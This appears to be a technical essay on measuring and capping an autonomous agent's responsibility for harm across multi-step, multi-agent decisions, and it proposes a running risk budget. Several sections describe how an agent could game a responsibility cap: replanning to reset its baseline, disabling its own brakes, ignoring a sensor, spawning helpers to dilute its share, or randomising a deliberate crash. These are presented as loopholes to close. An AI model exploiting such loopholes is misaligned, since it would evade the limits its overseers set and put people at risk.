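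Shapley values took longer to compute in the more cautious, Blackstone-consistent version. On a laptop, the time rose from 2 seconds with known policies to about 92 seconds for the four-agent problem, which has 66 states, and from about 0.5 to about 1.5 seconds for the two-agent grid.

An agent that wants to keep its future responsibility under a limit should use the highest estimate of its share, whereas a judge who wants to avoid unfair blame should use the lowest. Suppose the first vehicle at the junction never brakes and knows only that the second brakes at most half the time. The first vehicle's share is then between 0.56 and 0.64, so it should plan with 0.64. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that assigning too little blame can encourage bad behaviour, but they do not develop a version of their approach for planners.

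They also point out that their measures depend only on results, not on whether anyone broke a rule. In one of their examples, a driver runs a stop sign and could have done nothing else to avoid the accident that follows. The other driver was under the speed limit, but would probably have avoided the accident by speeding. All the methods above assign more blame to the second driver. A planner that minimised this blame would speed whenever speeding helped, so the model would need traffic rules as a separate constraint.

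### Tracing one bad result to particular decisions

An expected return averages over all possible outcomes. In the later paper *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) instead ask which decisions caused a particular outcome. In their model, each agent sees only part of the state and acts on an *information state*, a summary of what it has seen and done.

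To work out what would have happened under a different action, Triantafyllou and colleagues rewrite each random event as a fixed rule applied to hidden noise, then replay the run with the same noise and the new action. The probabilities alone do not determine the result, because different sets of rules can produce the same probabilities but imply different outcomes for a particular replayed run. They therefore have to assume that the rules belong to one class. A planner that only needs the probabilities of future results does not need this assumption.

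They also revise the definition of a cause. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always does so unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. If he had held back the first time, he would have poisoned the water the second time, so saving the victim would take two changes. The ordinary but-for test therefore counts his *not* poisoning the water the second time as part of the cause of death. Under the new definition, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have been in the same information state in the alternative scenario. At the second chance, the assassin would have seen clean water instead of poisoned water, so only his first action counts.

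Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would be ½ for this assassin, but 1 for an assassin who would not have tried again. The new measure does not count such additional changes when calculating an agent's responsibility, so it gives both assassins 1. Otherwise, an agent could reduce its responsibility by planning to do more harm if its first attempt failed.

The researchers compared the definitions on a team version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. In one five-round draw, they found 19 combinations of a cause, an alternative action and background conditions that would each have turned the draw into a win. In six-round games, where the team takes 12 actions, Halpern and Pearl's standard definition wrongly treated at least two actions as causes in most runs. Correcting such errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change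 ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

These results came from an exhaustive search, which quickly becomes impractical in longer games. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) replaces it with a tree search that works within a fixed computing budget. The search concentrates on promising combinations of changes and discards branches that cannot alter the agents' degrees of responsibility. In three card games, it almost always came closer to the exact degrees than random search, brute-force search and simpler variants of itself did. When the noise was unknown, however, the approximation could be poor even with unlimited computing, because the observed run did not contain enough information about the noise.

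An agent could use this approach before acting by simulating many runs of its plan and averaging its degree of responsibility over them. The result would be close to Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which is also an expected degree of responsibility. But the agent would have to search for causes in every run, so it would need the faster method even for a modest number of them.

### One culprit or many shares

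Developers of systems built from several language models face a similar problem when a task fails. *BLADE* (2026) is meant to diagnose such failures by identifying one responsible agent and one decisive step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks assume each failed run has a single correct set of steps to blame. This assumption is doubtful even in a small card game, given the 19 explanations for one draw at Goofspiel. Identifying one agent and one step may be enough to decide what to repair, but it doesn't provide a quantity that an agent could keep under a limit.

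Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, treat the contributions of such agents as a cooperative game. They find that removing one agent at a time identifies bottlenecks as effectively as methods that consider many combinations, with much less computation. This is consistent with the poor results of marginal contribution in the four-agent test. Removing an agent from a working team shows whether the team needs it, but improving one agent in a failing team does not change the outcome if success requires several to improve. Lu and colleagues also audited a medical system and found that an agent's contribution to accurate diagnosis often did not match its contribution to ethical behaviour, a difference that a single return combining the two would hide.

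*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) divides the result of a run among individual actions instead of agents. Each action is a player in the Shapley formula, and the value of a set of actions is the expected difference in the result if those actions had been replaced. The shares again add up to the whole difference. Calculating them exactly would require considering every order of the actions, so the method estimates them from simulated alternatives. It then uses the estimates to train a better policy. An agent's total for a run is the sum of the shares of its actions, but each share depends on the complete run, including what happened after the action.

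## From a limit on each step to a limit on the whole run

Under Mu and Najib's measure, keeping a vehicle's responsibility for a crash small at each of a thousand crossings doesn't guarantee that its responsibility for crashing at all is small, although one of their theorems appears to imply that it does. The vehicle can get this guarantee by keeping a running total of a different quantity, the amount by which each decision raises the lowest crash probability it can still achieve.

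### Blameless at every step

Suppose a haulage firm buys brake units in batches of 1,000 and uses a new unit at each crossing. A batch from maker A contains exactly one dud, which is equally likely to be any of the units. A batch from maker B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being all duds and otherwise has none. The firm cannot test the units, so its only decision is which maker to use.

| | Maker A | Maker B | Avoidable part if the firm chooses A |
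|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a given crossing has a dud | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Probability that at least one crossing has a dud | 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Expected number of duds | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The firm is the only agent, so its share of responsibility is the whole avoidable probability. If it chooses maker A, its share is 0 for each of the thousand crossings and 0.999 for the run. With *H* crossings, the share for the run is 1 − 1/*H*. Even capping the firm's share at zero for every crossing would allow it to make a dud certain.

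This contradicts *sub-additivity*, which Mu and Najib claim to prove. Under sub-additivity, an agent's share for "φ₁ or φ₂" is never more than its share for φ₁ plus its share for φ₂. With batches of two, choosing maker A gives a share of 0 for each crossing but ½ for "at least one of them".

Limiting each step does bound the expected number of bad steps. If the avoidable probability of a bad step is at most *d* at each of *H* steps, the avoidable part of the expected number is at most *Hd*. By this standard, the two makers are equally good. The standard may be enough for minor harms that can recur, but it is not enough when a single failure is a disaster.

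We can also repair the limits by changing the outcomes. Let the outcome for step *t* be "the *first* bad step is step *t*". At most one of these outcomes can happen, so their avoidable probabilities add up to at least the avoidable probability of the run. With maker A, the avoidable probability is 0 for the first crossing and 0.001 for each of the other 999, which gives a total of exactly 0.999. But the total can be far too high. If harm is inevitable and the agent can only choose when it happens, the total is 1 even though the avoidable probability of the run is 0.

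### Where the proofs go wrong

Mu and Najib make two mistakes in their proof. They first claim that a coalition's value for "φ₁ or φ₂" is at most the sum of its values for φ₁ and φ₂, and then conclude that the agents' shares obey the same inequality.

The comparison of values relies on the inequality

$$\min_x\,[f(x)+g(x)]\le\min_x f(x)+\min_x g(x),$$

where *f* and *g* are the probabilities of the two outcomes and *x* is what the agents outside the coalition do. The inequality should point the other way, because on the left a single choice of *x* has to serve both purposes. Suppose one worker opens two valves, which will flood a cellar and a workshop. A second worker has time to close only one valve, and closes the cellar's. The table gives the probability of each outcome when different workers keep to what they did and the others do their best to prevent it.

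| Outcome | Neither keeps to it | First worker only | Second worker only | Both | First worker's share | Second worker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellar floods | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Workshop floods | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| At least one floods | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second worker could have saved either room but not both, so the first worker's share for "at least one floods" is 1, more than 0 + ½. Sub-additivity fails even though the workers could have prevented all the flooding.

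The inference from values to shares fails because an agent's share depends on how much a coalition's value rises when the agent joins, not on how large the value is. With batches of two brake units, holding the firm to maker A raises the probability of at least one dud from ½ to 1. The sum of the probabilities for the two crossings starts higher, at 1, but does not rise.

Mu and Najib also claim *monotonicity*, meaning that if φ₁ implies φ₂, an agent's share for φ₂ is at least its share for φ₁. They noticed that this can fail when φ₂ is certain. For example, two vehicles that both brake at the icy junction each have a positive share for passing safely, but a share of 0 for "crash or pass". They therefore require φ₂ to be *avoidable*, meaning that its probability is below 1 under at least one strategy profile.

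That condition is too weak to guarantee monotonicity. Suppose a sliding car hits a wall with probability 0.9 if the driver steers left, and a hedge with probability 0.9 if she steers right. If she steers left, her share is 0.9 for hitting the wall but 0 for hitting something, since steering right would have been no better. Hitting something has a probability below 1, so Mu and Najib's condition holds, but monotonicity fails. The same case is a counterexample to their claim that shares for avoidable outcomes add up exactly when the outcomes cannot happen together, because her shares for the wall and the hedge add up to 0.9, while her share for hitting something is 0.

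We could instead require that the agents be able to rule out φ₂ completely. This restores monotonicity for a single agent but not for several. If one person leaves the front door open and another leaves the back door open, the first has a share of 1 for the front door being open but only ½ for at least one door being open.

Each of these shares is defensible, because steering left caused the damage to the wall but made no difference to whether the car hit something. But a planner who wants to limit responsibility for a whole run has to start from an outcome that describes the whole run.

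### Responsibility for a single decision

The planner can then divide responsibility for that outcome among decisions. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021) gives each decision on the path to an outcome a contribution between 0 and 1 and combines the contributions into a total. It treats raising the probability of harm as a reason for responsibility, separate from causing the harm. The paper is about backward-looking responsibility, but a contribution depends only on the agent's position and the action it takes, so an agent can compute it before acting.

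Their game trees contain chance moves with known probabilities and also *ambiguity*, where several outcomes are possible but their probabilities are unknown. They treat other agents' choices as ambiguous too. They argue that probabilities for these choices are hard to assess objectively and would let an agent excuse itself by pointing to what it expected others to do. A *scenario* fixes the outcome of every ambiguity, including other agents' choices, leaving only chance and the agent's own choices open.

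They propose three ways to measure a contribution:

- *Increase in guaranteed likelihood* is the rise in the lowest probability of harm that the agent could achieve if the scenario were as favourable as possible.
- *Risk taking* looks at the rise in the lowest achievable probability within each scenario and takes the largest.
- *Negligence* is the risk-taking figure minus the smallest risk-taking figure among the available actions.

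In one example, an autonomous vehicle approaches a deer. If the vehicle swerves, it avoids the deer with probability *p*. If it keeps going, it crashes only if the deer stays put, and nobody knows how likely that is. With *p* = 0.3, the contributions are as follows.

| | Swerve | Keep going |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in guaranteed likelihood | 0.7 | 0 |
| Risk taking | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Negligence | 0.4 | 0 |

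Continuing contributes nothing to guaranteed likelihood, because the deer might move. It contributes 0.3 to risk taking, because if the deer stays, swerving would have lowered the probability of a crash from 1 to 0.7. It is not negligent, because every action carries a risk of at least 0.3.

Hiller and colleagues compare the measures by the requirements, or *axioms*, that each satisfies.

| Requirement | Guaranteed likelihood | Risk taking | Negligence |
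|---|---|---|---|
| The same action on the same information contributes the same amount | No | Yes | Yes |
| If only one action is safe, taking it contributes 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| If only one action is harmful, taking it contributes 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Every group can plan to avoid all responsibility | Yes | No | Yes |
| Without chance or ambiguity, an avoidable harm leaves some group responsible | Yes | Yes | No |

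No measure can satisfy the first three requirements together. For example, suppose two vehicles are heading towards each other on a two-lane road. They miss only if both swerve to their own right or both to their own left, and neither can see what the other is doing. For the second vehicle, the matching swerve is the only safe action and should contribute 0, while the other swerve should contribute 1. But the second vehicle cannot tell which swerve matches, so by the first requirement a swerve to the right must contribute the same amount whichever way the first vehicle swerves. The risk-taking measure resolves this conflict by assigning every swerve a contribution of 1, and the negligence measure by assigning every swerve 0.

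### The increases add up

These disagreements disappear when a single agent in a Markov decision process can see the current state. All the uncertainty then has known probabilities, so there is only one scenario and at least one action has a risk-taking figure of 0, which makes the three measures equal.

To write it down, let *m*(*s*) be the lowest probability of the bad outcome that the agent can achieve from state *s*. We include in the state the time remaining and whether the outcome has already happened. The increase caused by taking action *a* in state *s* is

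$$r(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,m(s')-m(s).$$

The sum is the lowest probability the agent can still expect to achieve after taking *a*. Since *m*(*s*) is the smallest such sum over all actions, *r* is never negative and is 0 for at least one action in every state.

Now suppose the agent follows any strategy for *H* steps. By the definition of *r*, the expected value of *m* rises at each step by the expected increase:

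$$\mathbb{E}[m(s_{t+1})]=\mathbb{E}[m(s_t)]+\mathbb{E}[r(s_t,a_t)].$$

Adding these equations for all the steps leaves only the first and last values of *m*. At the end nothing remains to decide, so *m* is 1 if the outcome φ happened and 0 if it did not, and its expected value is the probability of φ. Therefore

$$P(\varphi)-m(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The left side is the avoidable probability of the whole run. Hiller and colleagues do not derive this identity. Reinforcement-learning researchers use a version with reward in place of harm, which they call the performance difference lemma.

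Choosing maker A raises the lowest achievable probability of at least one dud from 0.001 to 1, an increase of 0.999. The later crossings involve no decisions and add nothing. The total is correct because it uses the same outcome throughout, whereas the earlier calculation used a different outcome for each crossing.

Hiller and colleagues give an example with repeated decisions. The operator of a large machine sees a warning and can repair the machine or keep running it. Each of the first two runs has a 90% chance of ruining the machine. If it survives both, she has one last chance to repair it, and a third run will certainly ruin it. The first run has an increase of 0.9. The machine survives that run one time in ten, and a second run then has another increase of 0.9, so the expected total is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. A third run brings the expected total to 0.99 + 0.01 × 1 = 1. Each total equals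 the probability of ruining the machine if she plans to run it up to that many times.

Hiller and colleagues also assign 0.9, 0.99 and 1, but they do so by looking at a path that has already happened. If an operator ran the machine twice on that path, adding the contributions would give 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. To keep totals between 0 and 1, they recommend a *modified product*, which is 1 minus the product of the terms 1 − *r*, where *r* is each decision's contribution. They prove that this is the only method of combining contributions that meets four conditions: the total is linear in each contribution, it doesn't depend on who made each decision or when, decisions that contribute 0 have no effect, and a single contribution of 1 makes the total 1.

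The modified product equals the probability of harm here because each risk either ruins the machine or leaves it unchanged by the next decision. It can be too low if risks build up. Suppose a ship is certain to survive a storm with two pumps, sinks with probability ½ with one, and always sinks with none. A captain who gives away the pumps one after the other raises the probability of sinking by ½ each time. The two increases add up to 1, which is correct, while the modified product is only 0.75. A planner who capped the modified product at 0.8 could therefore choose actions that are certain to sink the ship.

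### Small risks taken many times

A cap on each decision limits the largest increase. Hiller and colleagues consider taking this maximum as another way to combine contributions, but point out that it doesn't change when an agent does something equally bad again. An average has the same weakness, and an agent can also lower its average by adding harmless decisions.

Suppose each decision may cause an increase of at most 0.001. If the agent always uses the full allowance, the avoidable probability of harm depends on whether each risk is resolved immediately, as at a crossing, or the risks build up, as when each decision adds wear to a part the agent will need later.

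| Number of decisions | Each risk settled at once | Risks build up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 1 |

The figure of 0.632 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰. Guaranteeing an avoidable probability of at most 0.01 over 1,000 decisions would require a cap of 0.00001 on each decision. Under that cap, an agent could not take a single risk of 0.005, even if it took no other risks.

Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2023), in *Group Responsibility for Exceeding Risk Threshold*, set a limit on the risk itself instead of on its increase. They call a group responsible for exceeding an acceptable risk α if the probability of the bad outcome is now above α, the group had a joint action at the previous step that would have kept it at or below α whatever the others did, and no smaller group had such an action. The bad outcome need not happen. In their example, Alice has been drinking and can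 take a taxi home, with a 0.01 probability of an accident, or drive, with a probability of 0.05. If α is 0.02, she is responsible for exceeding it when she drives, even if she gets home safely. She is not responsible if she takes a taxi and it crashes.

The definition works better for a single evening than over a hundred trips home, a case that Gladyshev and colleagues do not consider. If Alice always takes a taxi, her probability of at least one accident is 0.63. If she finds a cheaper way home with a risk of 0.019 per trip, the probability rises to 0.85, even though she never exceeds the threshold. The definition also does not restrain an agent that is already above the threshold and cannot get back under it in one step. Such an agent could raise the risk from 0.05 to 0.9 without becoming responsible.

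Like Mu and Najib's shares, responsibility for exceeding a threshold does not carry over reliably from one outcome to another. Gladyshev and colleagues prove that a group can be responsible for φ and for ψ but not for "φ and ψ". The brake units are an example for "or", since with a threshold of 0.001, the firm that chooses maker A is responsible for the run but not for any single crossing.

In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev and colleagues add definitions that need no threshold. A group can be responsible for failing to minimise a risk or for increasing it. In their example, a medical adviser has a patient who will die with probability 60% if untreated. Treatments A, B and C lower this to 55%, 30% and 10%. An adviser who chooses A or B fails to minimise the risk, but no choice increases it. The function *r* measures how far the risk under the chosen treatment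 exceeds the lowest available risk, which gives 0.45 for A, 0.20 for B and 0 for C.

They prefer the rule against increasing a risk in cases such as a car on a motorway, which has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its current speed, 0.005% if it accelerates and 0 if it parks. This rule forbids only accelerating, whereas a rule that required the car to minimise its risk would keep it parked. The rule against increasing a risk is sensible for one journey, but it doesn't limit the total risk over many. A car that makes 100,000 journeys at its current speed never increases its risk, yet it has a 63% chance of an accident.

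These definitions compare an agent's action with what it could have done one step earlier. Gladyshev and colleagues can extend them to any fixed number of steps, but their logic cannot express "at some point in the past". This restriction appears in the title of the 2023 paper's journal version, *Reasoning about group responsibility for exceeding risk threshold in one-shot games*.

### A budget carried in the state

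The identity suggests a limit that does hold over a long run. The agent starts with a budget *B* for the sum of its increases and may take only actions whose increase it can still afford. The agent never gets stuck, because every state has an action with an increase of 0. The increases add up to at most *B* on every possible run, so their expected sum is also at most *B*. By the identity,

$$P(\varphi)\le m(s_0)+B.$$

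This is true for any number of steps. Suppose a delivery vehicle saves a minute each time it crosses a junction without slowing down, but each such crossing raises the probability of a crash by 0.001. With a budget of 0.01, it may do this ten times, whether it makes a hundred crossings or a million. The probability of a crash from these ten crossings is 0.00996.

Because the state has to include the remaining budget, each original state becomes eleven states, one for each budget from 0 to 10 fast crossings. Ordinary planning methods can then find the best way to use the crossings, perhaps by saving them for days when a delay would be harmful.

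In most problems the increases are not all multiples of one number, so there could be too many possible budgets to list. The planner can round each increase up to a multiple of some small unit. The guarantee still holds because rounding up never subtracts too little from the budget. However, even a very small increase then uses up a whole unit. If the unit is 0.0001, an action with an increase of 0.00001 uses ten times as much of the budget as it should.

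Even without rounding, the budget can be stricter than the bound requires. A vehicle with a budget of 0.5 may make 500 fast crossings, which lead to a crash with probability 0.39. It could make 692 and still keep that probability below 0.5. This is because a vehicle that survives has every risk it took counted against its budget, while the expected sum also includes runs that end early in a crash and so accumulate less risk.

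### The link to constrained decision processes

A planner who finds this too strict can limit the expected sum instead. The problem then becomes a *constrained Markov decision process*, an MDP in which each action has a cost as well as a reward. The agent looks for the strategy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit. Linear programming solves finite problems of this kind, and the best strategy may have to choose some actions at random.

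If the cost of an action is its increase *r*, the constraint is the same as requiring *P*(φ) to be at most *m*(*s*₀) + *B*. Assigning a cost of 1 to the bad outcome and 0 to everything else would therefore permit the same strategies. Costs based on *r* are still useful because the agent knows them when it makes each decision, whereas a cost for the outcome is incurred only after the harm is done, when it is too late to save any budget.

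Whether the limit applies to the expected sum or to every run affects what the agent may do. Suppose *B* is 0.01 and the agent makes one decision, between a slow action with no increase and a fast one with an increase of 0.02. It can never take the fast action under the running budget, but it can take it with probability 0.5 under the expected limit.

That seems harmless, but the expected limit also permits much worse strategies. Once per run, at the start, a vehicle could choose at random, with probability 0.01, to crash on purpose, and otherwise drive with perfect care. Its expected sum of increases would be 0.01. The running budget rules this out, because crashing on purpose has an increase of 1 and no run's total may exceed 0.01. The running budget is the better limit for an agent whose individual decisions matter, and not only its long-run statistics.

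### When other agents' behaviour has no probabilities

An agent can use *r* among other agents if it can treat their strategies as fixed, because the game then becomes an MDP. If it has no probabilities for what they will do, it can instead use the risk-taking figure of Hiller and colleagues. This figure is the largest increase over all scenarios, so the actual increase in any scenario is at most this large. The avoidable probability is therefore at most the expected sum of the risk-taking figures, and an agent that limits its total risk taking also limits the avoidable probability, whatever the others do.

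An agent may be unable to stay within a risk-taking budget. On the two-lane road, every swerve has a risk-taking figure of 1, so a vehicle with a budget of less than 1 has no permitted action. A negligence budget avoids this problem because the least risky action never uses any of it. But on this road neither swerve uses any of it, so the vehicles may crash with their full budgets remaining.

A better measure would not remove this conflict. Hiller and colleagues prove that if a measure treats situations alike when the agent cannot distinguish them, it cannot both give every group a way to avoid responsibility and ensure that for every avoidable harm, some group is responsible. But the conflict does not arise in every game. For example, at a junction where a vehicle is safe as long as it waits, waiting has a risk-taking figure of 0, and the vehicle can always choose it.

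### Runs without an end

The budget also works when the run has no last step, provided that the bad outcome is an event, such as a crash, that happens at a definite time if it happens. The increases must then have a finite sum. A fixed allowance of 0.001 per decision adds up without limit, and a vehicle that always uses it will eventually crash. Allowances that start at 0.005 and halve each time add up to 0.01, so the avoidable probability never exceeds 0.01.

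Shrinking the allowances towards zero is not enough. If the allowance at step *t* is 0.01/*t*, the sum grows without limit, though very slowly. If a vehicle uses each allowance in full and chance settles each risk immediately, the probability of a crash within a million steps is only about 0.13, but the vehicle is certain to crash eventually.

In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest positive increase, so a budget lets the agent take only a limited number of actions that cause any increase. If the smallest increase is 0.001 and the budget is 0.01, the agent can take at most ten such actions. After that, it must always choose the safest available action, however much reward it gives up.

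The identity can fail if the bad outcome is that something *never* happens. Suppose a vehicle has to deliver a parcel and each day can either deliver it or wait. However long it has waited, it can still deliver the parcel the next day, so the lowest achievable probability of never delivering it stays at 0. A vehicle that waits forever therefore uses none of its budget, even though it never delivers the parcel. A deadline solves the problem, because waiting on the last day raises the lowest achievable probability of failure from 0 to 1.

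## How replanning and other agents weaken a limit

A running budget limits harm over many decisions because it never resets. An agent that instead measures its responsibility from scratch each time it plans can keep every plan within a strict limit and still make harm certain.

### Where the measurement starts

Suppose a lorry driver can take a safe valley road or an icy mountain road, where she will crash with probability 0.9 whatever she does. She takes the mountain road. Since she is the only agent, Mu and Najib's measure assigns her the whole avoidable probability of a crash. That probability depends on the *baseline state*, the state from which we count her alternatives.

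| Baseline state | Crash probability under her plan | Lowest achievable probability | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the fork | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| On the mountain road | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

A cap of 0.1 rules out the mountain road if she checks her plan at the fork, but not if she first checks it after turning off.

Checking in every state doesn't solve the problem, because she can keep changing her plan. Suppose the mountain road is now less dangerous and has a turning place every kilometre. Each kilometre wears the brakes, which adds 0.1 to the lowest crash probability she can still achieve. At each turning place, she plans to drive one more kilometre and then turn back. Every plan covers the whole remaining journey and has a share of only 0.1, but after ten kilometres a crash is certain. If she had planned at the fork to drive all ten, her share would have been 1.

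Mu and Najib's logic always computes the degree of responsibility from the model's initial state, even in a formula about a later state. Requiring a degree of at most 0.1 in every later state therefore only repeats the first check. This works for an agent that keeps to its plan, but an agent that replans will usually build a new model that starts from its current position, which resets the baseline.

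Keeping the original baseline also has a drawback. Suppose the driver is already on the icy road and can choose between a crash probability of 0.9 and a certain crash. Measured from the fork, her share is 0.9 or 1. Both exceed the cap, so the cap does not favor the safer choice. A budget carried in the state rules out the certain crash, because the budget is already exhausted and she may take only actions that cause no further increase.

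### Searching the path for a missed chance

Baier and colleagues' strategic backward responsibility doesn't depend on a baseline, because it checks every state on the path for one where the agent could have guaranteed safety. If the driver crashes on the icy road, that state is the fork, where she could have guaranteed a safe journey by taking the valley road. She is therefore strategically responsible, with a value of 1, and changing her plan later can't alter this because the fork is still on her path.

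She can also use this definition before setting off. When an agent acts alone, its plan avoids any risk of strategic responsibility if and only if the agent never gives up a guarantee of safety. That condition rules out driving the first kilometre of the mountain road as well as the tenth.

But the search only counts prevention that is certain. If the probability of a crash on the valley road is 0.01, the driver can't guarantee safety from any state, so she is not strategically responsible for crashing on the icy road, even though choosing it raised the probability of a crash from 0.01 to 0.9. Recording the increase caused by each decision fixes this. The choice at the fork adds 0.89 to her total, and nothing she does later subtracts it. Under Hiller and colleagues' measures, a late repair likewise does not reduce the machine operator's responsibility.

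*Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) includes an axiom that a group's forward responsibility at any point must not exceed the backward responsibility it could end up with. Backward responsibility can still exceed forward responsibility, so a limit on forward responsibility does not limit backward responsibility. For example, once the driver is on the icy road, her forward responsibility is 0, although she may soon bear a great deal of backward responsibility.

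### Giving up options

An agent can also reduce its measured responsibility by making itself unable to help. Suppose the first vehicle disconnects its brakes before reaching the icy junction. Each cell gives the first vehicle's share, then the second's, calculated from Mu and Najib's crash probabilities.

| | Measured before the brakes are disconnected | Measured at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| **Second vehicle brakes** | 0.48 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
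| **Second vehicle does not brake** | 0.64 and 0.24 | 0 and 0.4 |

At the junction, the first vehicle's share of responsibility is 0 because it can no longer stop. If the second vehicle doesn't brake either, the second vehicle's share rises from 0.24 to 0.4, so the first vehicle has shifted some of its responsibility onto the second.

Looking for a missed guarantee does not help here, because the vehicles could crash even if both braked. The remedy is to measure from before the first vehicle disconnected its brakes. This requires a model that includes the decision to disconnect them, which a model of only the junction leaves out.

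### Choosing not to look

Suppose one of two roads is icy, each with probability ½, and a vehicle will crash if and only if it takes the icy one. It can first read a sensor that shows which road is safe. If it doesn't, either road carries a crash probability of ½, so the vehicle's share, measured from that point, is 0 whichever road it takes. Its share is ½ when measured from before that choice, because it could have read the sensor and taken the safe road.

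Baier and colleagues' search also covers this case. When the vehicle chooses a road without reading the sensor, it cannot distinguish the two possible states, so neither road guarantees safety. But earlier on its path, reading the sensor and then taking the safe road would have guaranteed safety, so the vehicle is strategically responsible if it crashes. Deleting a reading it has already taken would not remove its responsibility, because the definition assumes perfect recall.

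*Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* also requires an agent's forward responsibility to be the same at decision points it cannot distinguish. This requirement is fair to a vehicle without a sensor. But if we consider only the choice of road, the requirement also protects a vehicle that chose not to use its sensor.

As with the valley road, the search fails when nothing is certain. A sensor that is right 95% of the time lowers the crash probability from 0.5 to 0.05, but it can't guarantee that the vehicle avoids a crash, so the vehicle is not strategically responsible if it ignores the sensor. Ignoring it still raises the lowest achievable crash probability by 0.45.

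The search is also too strict when a perfect check exists but is slow. If the vehicle's usual road is icy one day in a thousand, skipping the check could still make it strategically responsible for a crash, however long the check takes. With a running budget, skipping the check deducts 0.001 from the budget, so the vehicle can save its checks for days when they matter more.

Mu and Najib assume that agents see the current state, so their model cannot directly represent a road whose condition the vehicle does not know. If the vehicle skips the sensor, the modeller can wait until it has chosen a road and then determine at random which road is icy. This gives the same crash probabilities, provided that skipping the sensor is an action in the model.

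### More agents, smaller shares

An agent's share also falls when more agents take part. Suppose *n* identical agents together make an avoidable harm certain. Their shares add up to 1 by efficiency and are equal by symmetry, so each is 1/*n*. Ten agents can therefore cause the harm while each stays within a cap of 0.1.

Baier and colleagues find the same pattern in a majority vote among an odd number *n* of voters, where each voter has a forward value of 1/*n*. They also consider a candidate who loses by 4 votes to 7. Any two of the seven opposing voters could have reversed the result by switching together, so each of the seven has a causal value of 1/7. The paper gives 1/4, but seven values of 1/4 would add up to more than 1.

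Each agent's share is 0.1 whether all ten had to act to cause the harm or one would have been enough. Any agent could have prevented the harm by refusing if all ten were needed, but nobody could have prevented it alone if one was enough. The cap therefore allows an agent with a veto to take part even when the harm is certain to result.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) discusses an example of Halpern's in which two factories can pollute a river and the fish die only if both do. If both pollute, both are responsible, which the paper calls *diffusion of responsibility*. Each factory's Shapley share is ½, so a cap of ½ lets both pollute even though either could have saved the fish.

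Since the shares add up to the avoidable probability, a designer can counter this by choosing the largest total she will tolerate, *D*, and giving each of *n* agents a cap of *D*/*n*. If *D* is 0.1, ten agents each get a cap of 0.01. This works only if she knows how many agents there are and they all obey their caps. Equal caps may be too strict for an agent that needs to take more risk than the others, so she could divide *D* unequally.

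She could instead try to ensure that no two agents are ever responsible at once. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that any decision procedure with this property must be an *elected dictatorship*, in which the process leads to one agent whose decision is final. With only two agents, it must be an ordinary dictatorship. This might suit a fleet of vehicles with a single dispatcher, but it would be a serious drawback for a committee.

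### Deciding which agents count as one

An agent that can create other agents can dilute its responsibility on purpose. Suppose it could cause a harm alone, which would give it a share of 1. If it creates nine helpers and divides the work so that all ten must act, each has a share of 0.1. Treating the creator and its helpers as one player restores the share of 1.

Merging several agents into one differs from adding up their shares when an independent agent is also involved. Suppose ten agents all act, one owner directs nine of them, and the tenth is independent.

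| Agents needed to cause the harm | Each agent's share | Sum of the owner's nine shares | Share of the nine as one player | Tenth agent's share after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any six | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

If all ten agents are needed, the owner of nine and the tenth agent each have a veto, so their shares of responsibility should be equal. If any six are enough, the tenth agent makes no difference because the owner already has enough. Counting the owner's nine agents separately therefore understates the tenth agent's share in the first case and overstates it in the second.

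If we merge agents as Baier and colleagues do, with pooled knowledge, a creator also cannot avoid responsibility by ignoring what its helpers report.

Somebody still has to decide which agents to merge. Hiller and colleagues allow any set of agents to form a group and leave the choice to whoever models the situation. An agent that models its own responsibility can choose the grouping that suits it best, so someone else should set the rule for merging before the agent starts planning. One reasonable rule would merge two agents if one can set the other's strategy. This clearly covers copies of a program that follow their creator's instructions, but it is less clear how to treat a contractor who usually follows instructions and sometimes refuses.

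Merging can also change where responsibility falls within a group. In an example from Hiller and colleagues, two parts of a distributed system can each run a costly test for a faulty component, and they miss the fault if neither does. The second part does not know whether the first ran the test. If we treat the parts separately, each contributes 1 on the risk-taking measure by skipping the test. If we treat them as a group, the first contributes 0 because the second could still run the test, while the second contributes 1. The paper lists 0 for both, but this does not follow from its definition, because once the first has skipped the test, the second makes the failure certain by skipping it too. The group's total is a sensible basis for a limit, but an engineer deciding what to repair would also want the separate figures.

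Another way to restore the creator's full share is to treat its helpers' programs as part of the environment and measure from before it created them. The creator is then the only agent, so its share is 1 if the helpers will certainly cause harm that would not otherwise happen. This avoids deciding whether the helpers are themselves agents, but assumes the creator knew, or could have found out, how they would behave.

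### Relying on other agents

Suppose a vehicle has a green light and a driver on the crossing road runs the red light with probability *q*. They crash if and only if both go. If the vehicle goes, the crash probability is *q* and its share is *q*/2, because either of them could have prevented the crash by stopping.

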